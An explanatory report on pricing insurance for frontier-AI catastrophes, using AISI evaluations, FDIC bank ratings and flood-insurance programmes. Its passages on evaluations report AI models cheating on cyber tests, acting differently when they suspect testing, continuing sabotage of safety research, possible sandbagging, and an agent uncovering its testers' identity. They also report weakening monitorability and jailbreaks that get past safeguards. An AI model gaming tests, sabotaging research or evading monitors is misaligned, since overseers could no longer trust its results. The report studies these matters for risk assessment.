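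AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some of the institute's tests measure what a model can do in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. Others check how hard the safeguards are to get around, or whether a model would sabotage safety research. AISI publishes many of its findings on its blog. In 2026 these included evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards and GPT-6 Astra in September.

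CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and AISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In July 2026 the two institutes reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. American developers work with CAISI on pre-release tests voluntarily, and an executive order of June 2026 kept it that way, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). CAISI has no statute of its own, but the House Science Committee advanced a bill the same month that would create one and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

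Developers can therefore refuse, and Anthropic has done so. Around the start of September 2026, it released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first submitting it to AISI. Jones, citing a *Financial Times* report, writes that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies. AISI tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release in November.

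Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to American organizations, though it may not have made this choice alone. It said it was working with the US government to widen access. Over the summer, the Trump administration had temporarily banned exports of the previous generation after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass its guardrails. A British underwriter would therefore need the goodwill of the US government as well as the developer.

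A developer can refuse testing only while it keeps the model on its own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, as AISI has done with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### One evaluation, from test to finding

AISI has built two cyber ranges, which are practice networks that an AI agent must attack through a long sequence of steps. The tester gives the agent a computing budget, lets it work alone, and counts how often it completes the whole attack. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes the results AISI reported in May 2026 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The model completed the first range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, and the second, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

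This is a clear finding about what the model can do, and an insurer could not have obtained it from questionnaires. But the measurement is rough, since a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. AISI also found that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability, so an attacker with more money than the testers may do better than the published score.

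Someone also has to read the records of each run. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Reaching the goal through a flaw in the test doesn't show that a model can do the intended task.

### From a score to a premium

Trout and colleagues offer a formula for pricing AI insurance. The insurer multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability per unit of use and by the amount of use. It adjusts the result for the system's design and safeguards, the sector where it is used, and accumulation risk, then divides by one minus its profit margin. With a 10 percent margin, a premium of $100 before profit becomes about $111.

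The formula is meant for businesses that use AI agents. An insurer can run a customer-service agent through thousands of ordinary conversations, count the mistakes, and use the result as a rough substitute for claims data. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, because there are no ordinary conditions in which to observe one. The underwriter has to estimate the probability from several components.

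The table shows the steps for one kind of event, an AI-assisted attack on essential infrastructure that exhausts the state's $100 billion layer. Every figure is invented for illustration except the size of the layer and the test score, which is Mythos Preview's result on Cooling Tower.

| Step | Figure | Result so far | Who might know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to misuse the model for such an attack | 1,000 a year | 1,000 attempts | The developer and intelligence agencies |
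| Share that get past the safeguards | 1 in 100 | 10 attempts | The institute, in part |
| Success rate on the test range | 3 in 10 | 3 successes | The institute |
| Allowance for a real network's defences | 1 in 10 | 0.3 break-ins | Cybersecurity agencies and network operators |
| Chance that a break-in becomes a disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 disasters a year | Infrastructure engineers, roughly |
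| Cost to the state's layer | $100 billion | $30 million a year | Catastrophe modellers |

The small number of test runs alone means the charge could be anywhere from about $7 million to $65 million. The other steps in the calculation affect it more. If the next model completes the range in 6 of 10 attempts, the charge doubles to $60 million. If the safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts rather than 99 percent, it rises to $300 million.

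AISI does test safeguards, and its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a fortyfold improvement, according to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But they found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A fortyfold increase in effort also does not mean a fortyfold fall in misuse, because a casual user may give up after an hour while a hostile government can assign a team to the problem for a month.

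The institutes know much less about exposure, meaning how many people use a model and for what. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5.1 only to selected organizations and checks the credentials of those that want it for cyber defence. Opening the same model to the public would make the risk much higher without changing the capability score. The developer holds the usage records that would show the difference.

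How much danger a developer adds also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. An attacker who cannot get past a developer's safeguards can therefore wait about half a year and download a model that is about as capable. This suggests that a new model adds the most danger in its first months, and that a charge based on its score at release would overstate the danger it adds later in the year.

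The institutes are therefore better at comparing developers than at estimating the level of risk. AISI can test models from several companies on the same range with the same budget, and attack their safeguards with the same methods. An error in the estimated chance that a break-in becomes a disaster would then affect every developer's figure equally, so an institute's rankings, combined with usage data, could help divide a fixed total charge among developers.

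### Scores from classified tests

Trout and colleagues want governments to share summary scores from classified tests with insurers, as part of the bargain for a backstop. To judge whether a model helps someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a tester must know which steps in making one are hard and whether the model's advice would work. Governments classify much of that knowledge, and a private firm that assembled it to write a test would become a target for theft. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation, which Khan reproduces with her comments, similarly lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing environments among the things that no private company can replicate.

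An insurer that received only a grade from 1 to 5 for each hazard, without the questions or the answers, could not tell whether a model rated 4 for biological weapons was twice as dangerous as one rated 3 or a hundred times as dangerous. Property insurers already use grades that they do not produce themselves. The Insurance Services Office, a private ratings body, scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 on how well they can fight fires, and Trout and colleagues note that property insurers charge less where the score is higher. But those scores are based on published fire-safety standards, and insurers can check them against many years of fires.

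Secrecy causes other problems. A developer would struggle to appeal against a grade if it could not see the evidence. An attacker who saw a leaked grade would know which model to try first. Khan adds that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use classified knowledge in model testing do not yet exist in usable form, and that creating them may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

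The proposal makes the most sense for the private layers. For the backstop, the state bears the loss, so its own cleared staff could use the full results to set the developer's charge, without reducing a long technical report to a single digit. However, the state might be unable to tell a legislator in public why one developer paid three times as much as another.

### Models that suspect a test

A safety test is useful to an underwriter only if the model behaves much the same way outside the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

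A model can consider that it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic has looked for an effect on behavior by examining the model's internal activity during its own audits. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. An underwriter would need to know both the size and the direction of the effect to correct the results.

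The correction could be large. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96 percent of test runs and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5 percent of the rest. The test would record misbehaviour in 0.2 percent of runs. If the model never suspected a test in real use, it would misbehave 5 percent of the time, which is 25 times the measured rate, but the measured rate would be accurate if it suspected a test just as often in real use.

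Real evaluation results are already hard to interpret. In April 2026 AISI checked whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage safety research that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so in 7 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI warned readers to interpret the results cautiously, partly because models increasingly recognize evaluations and partly because the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour. The same caution would apply to an underwriter considering a discount for Opus 4.7.

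It is difficult to hide a test from the AI system being tested. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working conditions and has studied what an agent can learn about its surroundings. In one experiment, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

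Tests of capability are more reliable than tests of behaviour. A model that completes Cooling Tower can carry out that attack, whether or not it suspected it was being tested. It could hide the ability only by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An underwriter can therefore rely more on evidence about what criminals could do with a model than on evidence about what the model might do by itself.

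The same problem affects the systems developers use to monitor their models. One AI model now commonly reviews another's actions and written reasoning. During AISI's pre-release tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make this review possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) reports that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated. An underwriter that gave a discount for monitoring in January might have to withdraw it by the summer.

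Testing can also cause harm, as AISI (2026) acknowledged after models in its July evaluations took unauthorized actions against people outside the test.

### Access once the results cost money

Developers currently benefit from giving AISI access because its findings help them strengthen their safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. A bad result does not automatically cost them anything now, but with insurance it would raise their annual charge. In the worked example, a finding that the safeguards stopped only 90 percent of attempts would add $270 million.

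A developer facing a bill like that could limit testing without refusing it outright. It could submit the model only a few days before release, offer an early version, or withhold the version without safeguards that testers need to measure its full capability. Each of these would look like cooperation from outside. An underwriter would have to specify the access it wanted in detail, including which versions, how long before release and with what computing budget.

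Trout and colleagues suggest charging meaningfully lower premiums to applicants who allow deeper testing. The underwriter could go further and charge the top rate for any model it had not examined, so that a developer would pay more for withholding a model than for a mediocre test result. This would work only if cover were compulsory, because otherwise the developer with most to hide could go without it.

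Such a scheme could also damage the institutes' current work. AISI has tested the internal monitors of frontier companies, which requires the companies to reveal weaknesses that outsiders could not easily find. They may reveal fewer if each weakness could raise their premiums. A government could reduce this risk by giving the underwriting tests to a separate team with a legal right of access, while AISI continued its cooperative research. But the two teams would need many of the same scarce specialists, and developers would want a firm assurance that the teams would not share findings.

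### CAISI's role in the draft American law

American legislators have proposed giving CAISI firmer authority. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). CAISI would license the private verifiers, receive $100 million a year and be able to order extra audits.

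CSIS also wants governments to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems against set standards. It argues that insurers cannot price AI, mainly because they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Licensed verifiers would help with that, but two developers could pass an audit against the same standard while posing very different risks. For an underwriter, the power to order extra audits may be the most useful part of the draft, because CAISI could send auditors back after an incident or a sudden jump in capability without waiting for the next scheduled visit.

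The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported. On 23 July Obernolte introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It includes independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In late August the bill was still awaiting a committee markup. Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing to hold one in September and to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

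Two developers have proposed a more direct role for government testers. OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan observes that the rule would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests. The limits of OpenAI's version would be less of a problem for an underwriter than for a regulator, because the underwriter could charge the top rate until CAISI finished its evaluation.

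Khan also questions the need for a new industry of private assessors. With only about five frontier developers, she argues, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. The government would still lack some of the tests it needs. She notes that there is no accepted way to measure the risk of losing control of a model, and that OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one with the companies that would be assessed.

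## Could examiners' ratings set the premium, as they do for banks?

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is a US government agency that repays depositors, up to $250,000 each, when their bank fails. Banks pay for this insurance, and since 1993 the FDIC has charged riskier banks more. Part of each bank's charge depends on a supervisory rating, a score that government examiners give the bank after inspecting it. An AI backstop could work the same way, with state examiners rating each frontier developer and a published formula converting the rating into a premium.

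### How examiners rate a bank

The rating is called CAMELS, after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the FDIC lose anything. Asset quality depends mostly on whether borrowers are repaying their loans, and liquidity is the bank's ability to find cash when depositors want it. Examiners score each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

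They then give the bank a composite rating on the same scale. They choose it by judgment rather than by averaging the component ratings, and the rules have long called for "special consideration" of management. The supervisory agencies analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that management had been the most influential component (Federal Register notice, 2026).

Examiners inspect most small banks on site every 12 or 18 months. They read loan files, question managers and check records, so they learn things that outsiders cannot get from a bank's published accounts. A new rule could move nearly 200 more banks to the 18-month interval, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. Examiners tell the bank its rating, but the bank may not publish it.

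### One bank's premium

The FDIC sets premiums for small banks it has insured for at least five years using a formula in Part 327 of Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). The formula combines seven financial ratios with a weighted average of examiners' ratings on the six CAMELS components. Capital and management count for 25 percent each, asset quality for 20 percent, and the other three for 10 percent each. The copy of the rule on CustomsMobile still listed 25 percent each for capital and management when checked in August 2026.

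The table works through the formula for an invented bank rated 2 on every component, with results in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Item | The bank's figure | Multiplier | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting amount | | | 9.352 |
| Weighted CAMELS average | 2.00 | 1.519 | 3.038 |
| Capital as a share of assets | 9.0% | −1.264 | −11.376 |
| Pre-tax income as a share of assets | 1.1% | −0.720 | −0.792 |
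| Loans not being repaid | 0.8% | 0.942 | 0.754 |
| Foreclosed property | 0.1% | 0.533 | 0.053 |
| Deposits bought through brokers, above 10% of assets | 0 | 0.264 | 0 |
| Asset growth above 10% a year | 0 | 0.061 | 0 |
| Loan mix index | 80 | 0.081 | 6.480 |
| Annual rate | | | 7.509 |

To calculate the loan mix index, the FDIC multiplies each type of loan's share of the bank's assets by the rate at which banks have written off such loans. The rate is about 4.5 percent for construction loans and about 0.24 percent for farm loans, so a bank that lends to builders pays more than one that lends to farmers.

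The FDIC applies the annual rate to the bank's assessment base, which is roughly its assets minus its capital. If the base is $1 billion, this bank pays about $751,000 a year.

Suppose examiners downgrade the management rating from 2 to 3. The weighted average rises by 0.25, which adds 0.38 basis points to the rate and raises the bill by $38,000, or 5 percent, to about $789,000. If the bank's capital fell from 9 to 8 percent of assets instead, the bill would go up by $126,000, more than three times as much.

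Examiners have more influence through the composite rating, because it sets the minimum and maximum rate a bank can pay. A bank with a composite of 1 or 2 pays between 5 and 18 basis points, one with a 3 pays between 8 and 32, and one with a 4 or 5 pays between 18 and 32. If the management downgrade also moved the composite from 2 to 3, the invented bank would pay the new minimum of 8 basis points, or $800,000. A composite of 4 would raise its premium to at least $1.8 million, even if its financial ratios hadn't changed.

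The FDIC sets the general level of these rates according to how much money it wants in its insurance fund, so the level has little to do with any one bank's risk. Its target is 2 percent of the deposits it insures. The fund held $145.3 billion in June 2025, or 1.36 percent, according to RegReport's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025). Once the fund reaches 2 percent, a lower rate schedule applies and the invented bank's rate falls to about 4.4 basis points. That would save the bank $309,000 a year, eight times the cost of the management downgrade. An AI underwriter would also have to decide how much to collect in total and how to divide it among developers. The FDIC decides these separately, using its fund target for the total and ratings and ratios for each bank's share.

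Regulators can quickly change the total that banks pay. In June 2026 the FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026) proposed cutting small banks' rates by 2 basis points and raising the size limit for a small bank from $10 billion of assets to $30 billion. The Kansas City Fed estimates that established community banks' total yearly charges would drop from $1.6 billion to $1.1 billion. According to S&P Global, another 76 banks would move from the large-bank method to the small-bank method.

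### The scorecard for large banks

For large banks, the FDIC instead uses a scorecard that combines a performance score and a loss severity score. CAMELS makes up 30 percent of the performance score, according to the rule at LegalFix. The rest comes from financial measures of how well the bank could survive losses on its assets or a loss of funding. Loss severity is an estimate of how much the FDIC would lose if the bank failed. The FDIC converts the total score into an annual rate, multiplies it by the assessment base and collects a quarter of the result every three months, according to vLex's *Assessments, Large Bank Pricing*.

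The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Subpart A of Part 327* gives the equation for converting the weighted CAMELS average, C, into a score between 25 and 100, S = 25 + (20/3) × (C² − 1). A bank with a 2 on every component scores 45. A one-point management downgrade raises its average to 2.25 and its score to 52.1. Because the average is squared, each further downgrade adds more to the score than the one before.

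The downgrade adds 2.1 points to the performance score after the 30 percent weighting. The rate stays at its minimum for total scores up to 30, then climbs increasingly steeply to its maximum at 90. If the bank's total score was 45, with no adjustment for loss severity, the downgrade raises the rate from about 7.5 to 8.0 basis points.

### What the ratings add

The FDIC can collect a financial ratio at almost no cost, while an examination takes a team weeks. Examiners' ratings are worth paying for only if they contain information that the accounts do not. Correia and co-authors (2025), cited in the Federal Register notice, found that supervisory ratings were more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet measures alone.

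That information goes out of date. Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther, in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (1995), compared ratings with a statistical model that used only public accounting data, and checked how well each separated banks that later failed from banks that survived. When examiners had not visited for more than two quarters, the model usually did better, because it used new accounts every quarter while a rating stayed the same until the next examination. The two findings are compatible, since an old rating can predict failure less well than fresh accounts and still add information to them, and the FDIC's formula uses both ratings and accounting data.

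Investors also judge banks, and they risk their own money when they do. In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (2000), Allen Berger, Sally Davies and Mark Flannery tested whether supervisors, bond-rating agencies or shareholders were first to anticipate changes at large US bank holding companies. Supervisors and bond-rating agencies each knew some things before the other did. But overall, supervisors predicted later performance much less accurately than the bond and stock markets, except perhaps just after an inspection.

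An AI underwriter could not rely on markets in the same way. A bank's failure costs both its bondholders and the FDIC money, so the bondholders have reason to study the risk that the FDIC insures. An AI developer's shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a model caused $100 billion of damage to other people, the developer's share price would reflect only the part that the company might have to pay.

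Ratings also depend on who gives them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compares the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks. The two take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed in advance, so a bank cannot choose its examiner. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans while federal examiners were in charge, and bank failures were more common in states whose examiners were more lenient than federal examiners.

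Agarwal and his co-authors relate the gap to differences in how much weight regulators give local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in their resources. They found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks out of self-interest, such as the hope of a later job in the industry. An AI agency that supervised only five companies, all important to the national economy, might also hesitate, for economic reasons, to downgrade one. The study's design could help detect this if two teams rated the same developer independently and compared results. Any gap would show, before any disaster, how much the premium depended on the choice of team. Agreement would be less informative, since both teams could make the same mistake.

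### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 90% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The FDIC first estimated its loss at about $20 billion.

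Examiners had noticed many of the bank's problems, according to *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. In late 2021, they issued six findings about how the bank planned for a shortage of cash. In May 2022 they issued three more, on its board's weak oversight, its risk management and its internal audit. But they had rated management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, despite seeing repeated weaknesses, and lowered that rating to 3 only in the summer of 2022. In November they criticized the way the bank modelled interest-rate risk and planned to lower its rating for that risk as well, but the bank failed first. By then it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

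The FDIC supervised Signature Bank, which failed two days later. The agency's 2023 review similarly found that it could have escalated its actions sooner and finished its examination reports faster.

A faster downgrade would have barely changed the premium. Silicon Valley Bank's assessment base was roughly $195 billion. If its total score was 45, as in the scorecard example, the management downgrade added about $10 million a year to its bill. The FDIC's loss came to about 10 percent of the base, so the rate before the downgrade, 7.5 basis points, was a fair price for a bank with a 0.73 percent chance of failing each year. The downgrade raised that implied chance to 0.78 percent about seven months before the bank collapsed.

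The scorecard's financial measures also failed to reflect the danger. In one measure, a high share of "core" deposits counts as a sign of stable funding, but core deposits include ordinary accounts above the insured limit, which were the ones customers emptied. Accounting rules let the bank leave unrealized losses out of its capital if it intended to hold the bonds until they matured. At the end of 2022 those losses were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity.

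A state could make an AI premium respond more strongly to ratings by choosing larger multipliers. But this would give developers more reason to fight downgrades, and Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were slow to downgrade the bank even though little premium was at stake. The lower management rating also restricted the parent company's growth, which was a stronger tool than the premium. An AI rating might likewise do more good if a poor score limited what a developer could train or release.

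### The 2026 revision

Supervisors have since moved to give management less weight. On December 4, 2026, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank agencies agree on common standards, announced the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years. The final version keeps the basic structure and focuses on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile, according to the FFIEC (2026). It is a recommendation until each agency adopts it. Examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, will use the old system until then, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

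The version proposed in May would have ended the "special consideration" for management. Examiners would generally have rated management 3 or worse only when weak risk management created "material financial risk" for the bank, though they could also have done so for unreliable reporting, failure to safeguard assets or serious breaches of the law. They would no longer have considered evidence of how well managers responded to recommendations from auditors and supervisors, such as the 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank.

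The agencies argued that focusing too much on paperwork can let financial dangers go unnoticed. They acknowledged that the change might make ratings less informative, but thought this unlikely. Rossi (2026) replied in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future problems. Some in the industry wanted to go further and drop the management rating, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*. Jauquet, Denson and colleagues (2026) reported in *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated* that others asked for a separate technology rating, or for regulators to publish composite ratings after 90 or 180 days.

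Banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the proposal did not define "material financial risk" (Campbell, 2026, *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*). In August, the OCC and the FDIC still used the idea in other rules, which direct examiners to focus on material financial risks and limit how far back supervisors can look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

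A new definition can change ratings even if the banks stay the same. The Federal Reserve also recently revised its separate rating system for the largest banking groups. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion of assets now count as well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. Some of them may have improved, but the percentage alone can't show how many. If the CAMELS revision has a similar effect, many premiums will fall without the FDIC changing its formula. Developers in an AI scheme would have the same incentive to lobby over the rating definitions, where few outsiders would notice.

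The new emphasis on financial condition would be especially hard to apply to AI developers. A bank's bad loans eventually appear in its accounts, but a developer can be highly profitable on the day its model causes a disaster. Examiners of an AI company would have to rely mostly on judgments about its management and procedures, which bank supervisors are now giving less weight.

### A hypothetical rating for AI developers

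An AI version of CAMELS might have the six components below. The weights, ratings and dollar amounts are invented. As with banks, 1 is the best rating and 5 the worst.

| Component | What examiners would check | Weight | Rating | Weighted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Whether an outsider or employee could steal the model | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| Safeguards | How hard it is to get dangerous help from the model | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
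| Testing | Whether the developer looks for dangerous abilities early enough | 15% | 2 | 0.30 |
| Governance | Whether managers will delay a profitable release over a safety problem | 15% | 3 | 0.45 |
| Incident response | How quickly staff can detect, stop and reconstruct an incident | 10% | 2 | 0.20 |
| Financial strength | Whether the developer could pay its retention and its share of an industry pool | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
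| Total | | 100% | | 2.30 |

Suppose the state wants to collect $1 billion a year from five developers of similar size, and the other four each have an average of 2.00. To divide the total, someone has to decide how much each extra point raises a developer's risk. If each point doubles the risk, the developer in the table is 1.23 times as risky as each of the others and pays 1.23/5.23 of the total, or $235 million. The next table shows its charge under three assumptions, before and after examiners lower its governance rating from 3 to 4.

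| Effect of one extra point | Charge before the downgrade | Charge after the downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on risk | $200 million | $200 million |
| Risk doubles | $235 million | $255 million |
| Risk rises tenfold | $333 million | $413 million |

The same downgrade costs the developer $0, $19 million or $81 million a year, depending on the assumption. Even if the examiners did their work perfectly, they could not tell which amount was right.

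The weighted average can also hide a very bad score on one component. A developer with a 5 for security and a 1 for everything else would average 2.00, the same as a developer with a 2 on every component. But if anyone can steal the model, good safeguards and strong finances offer little protection, because the thief can remove the safeguards. A possible solution, based on the FDIC's minimum rates, is for examiners to give each developer a composite rating by judgment. A very bad score on one component could then put the developer in a band with a high minimum charge.

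### Thousands of banks and five developers

The FDIC can estimate how much riskier a bank becomes as its rating worsens because it has seen so many banks fail. Between 2008 and 2012 alone, 465 insured banks failed. The FDIC's small-bank formula comes from a statistical model of the probability that a bank will fail within three years (FDIC, *Assessments*). Of the 6,191 insured institutions at the end of 2015, 6,080 were established small banks (FDIC 2016). If that number held for ten years, the agency would have 60,800 yearly observations of small banks.

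Tracking five AI developers for ten years would yield 50 yearly observations, quite possibly without a single catastrophe. An analyst could not estimate any of the eight multipliers in the FDIC's formula from that record. Smaller incidents would supply more data, but a developer with many minor incidents might have more users or report more honestly rather than be riskier.

Banks also file standard accounts every quarter, with figures that mean much the same thing at every bank. Capital divided by assets, for example, is a fairly direct measure of how much a bank can lose before it fails. AI has no equivalent measure of how close a developer is to causing a disaster. An underwriter could measure how many hours testers need to get past a model's safeguards, or what share of staff have access to the model, but once such a number affected the premium, developers would work to improve that number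 in particular. Financial strength is the one component of the hypothetical rating that examiners could measure with ordinary ratios, and it mainly shows whether a developer could pay for a disaster.

The FDIC also has a sensible assessment base. A bank with twice the assets can usually cost the fund about twice as much, so the agency can set a rate and multiply it by the base. For AI, a state would have to choose between revenue, computing power, number of users and other measures. If it chose revenue, a small developer with poor security would pay a tenth as much as a company with ten times its revenue, even though it could lose a model that does as much damage.

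AI ratings would probably also go out of date sooner than bank ratings, which Cole and Gunther found stayed current for about six months. Examiners would need to update a developer's rating with each major model, which would be easier if they worked inside the company, as assessors already do at some AI developers.

An AI scheme could still use part of the FDIC's latest proposal. Large banks would get a discount of half a basis point for giving the agency access to internal systems or service providers, so that it could get the information needed to sell or run the bank after a failure. They could get another half a basis point for showing that they can quickly assemble the information a buyer would want. On the figures used above, either discount would be worth about as much as one point on the management rating. An AI underwriter could charge less to a developer that kept complete logs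 and proved in a drill that it could hand them over within hours. Examiners can check both the logs and the drill without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

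## Could private insurers run a public programme on the state's behalf?

A government without enough examiners could hire insurance companies to run an AI backstop. Insurers already know how to issue policies, collect premiums and settle claims. The US government uses them in its programmes for floods, crop losses and terrorist attacks, but the terms give insurers very different incentives to study the risk in each one.

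| Programme | Who sets the price | Who handles claims | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | The government | Private insurers, under federal rules | The government |
| Crops | The government | Private insurers, under federal rules | The government and the insurers, in shares that vary by policy |
| Terrorism | Private insurers, which pay nothing in advance for federal cover | Private insurers | Insurers first, then mostly the government |

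### Flood insurers work for a fee

Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, when few private insurers would cover floods. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs it. The programme struggled to attract customers until it began working with private insurers and their agents, according to *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer* (Collier, Keys and Mulder, 2026). Since 1983, "Write Your Own" companies have sold federal flood policies under their own names, so some customers don't realize they are buying from the government.

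FEMA's *Write Your Own Flood Insurance Company List* had 49 entries in April 2026. A year earlier, 47 companies sold 87.6 percent of the National Flood Insurance Program's policies and a federal contractor handled the rest (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, 2025). The programme now has 4.55 million policies, compared with about 643,000 flood policies that private insurers sell at their own risk (Congressional Research Service, *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program*, 2026).

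These companies are servicing agents that sell policies and handle claims but bear none of the flood losses. Their latest contract, FEMA's *WYO Financial Assistance/Subsidy Arrangement* (2026), took effect on December 1. FEMA sets the premiums and terms and decides where companies may sell. The companies pay claims from federal money. If that money runs out, FEMA tells them to stop paying, and they don't have to use their own funds.

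A company keeps 15 percent of each premium to pay its agents. It also keeps an allowance for other expenses, which FEMA bases on average costs in five other kinds of property insurance. The company collects fees for handling claims as well. FEMA can add bonuses for companies that meet marketing goals, up to a total of 2 percent of all the premiums the companies collect.

A company loses nothing by insuring a house that is likely to flood, because only its claims fees depend on whether the house floods, and a flood increases them. If it sells a policy for $1,000, it keeps $150 for commission even if the fair price for that house is $5,000. It also couldn't act on a better estimate of the risk, because it cannot change the price, and FEMA can deny cover only to properties that break local floodplain rules.

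FEMA therefore has to judge the risk itself. Its newest pricing method, Risk Rating 2.0, estimates each property's risk from catastrophe models and other data. But Congress limits most increases on a main home to 18 percent a year, and GAO estimated that 95 percent of policies might not reach their full price until 2037. The programme still owed the Treasury $22.5 billion in 2025, even after Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. Collier and colleagues conclude that a government is good at bearing large losses that strike many people at once, but much worse at setting prices that voters can see. Few voters would notice a premium that only five AI developers paid, but those developers could afford to lobby against it.

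FEMA has also struggled to work out what the companies' services are worth. In 2009 GAO found that FEMA had paid six of them $327.1 million more than their actual expenses (Claims Journal, 2009). Companies were keeping 30 to 40 percent of the premiums they collected. Congress ordered a new payment method in 2012, but FEMA still had none four years later. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2016) found that companies reported their flood costs so inconsistently that FEMA could not tell how much profit they made. By July 2025 FEMA had suspended its efforts to understand these costs and profits. In May 2026 a federal review council again recommended paying companies according to their costs.

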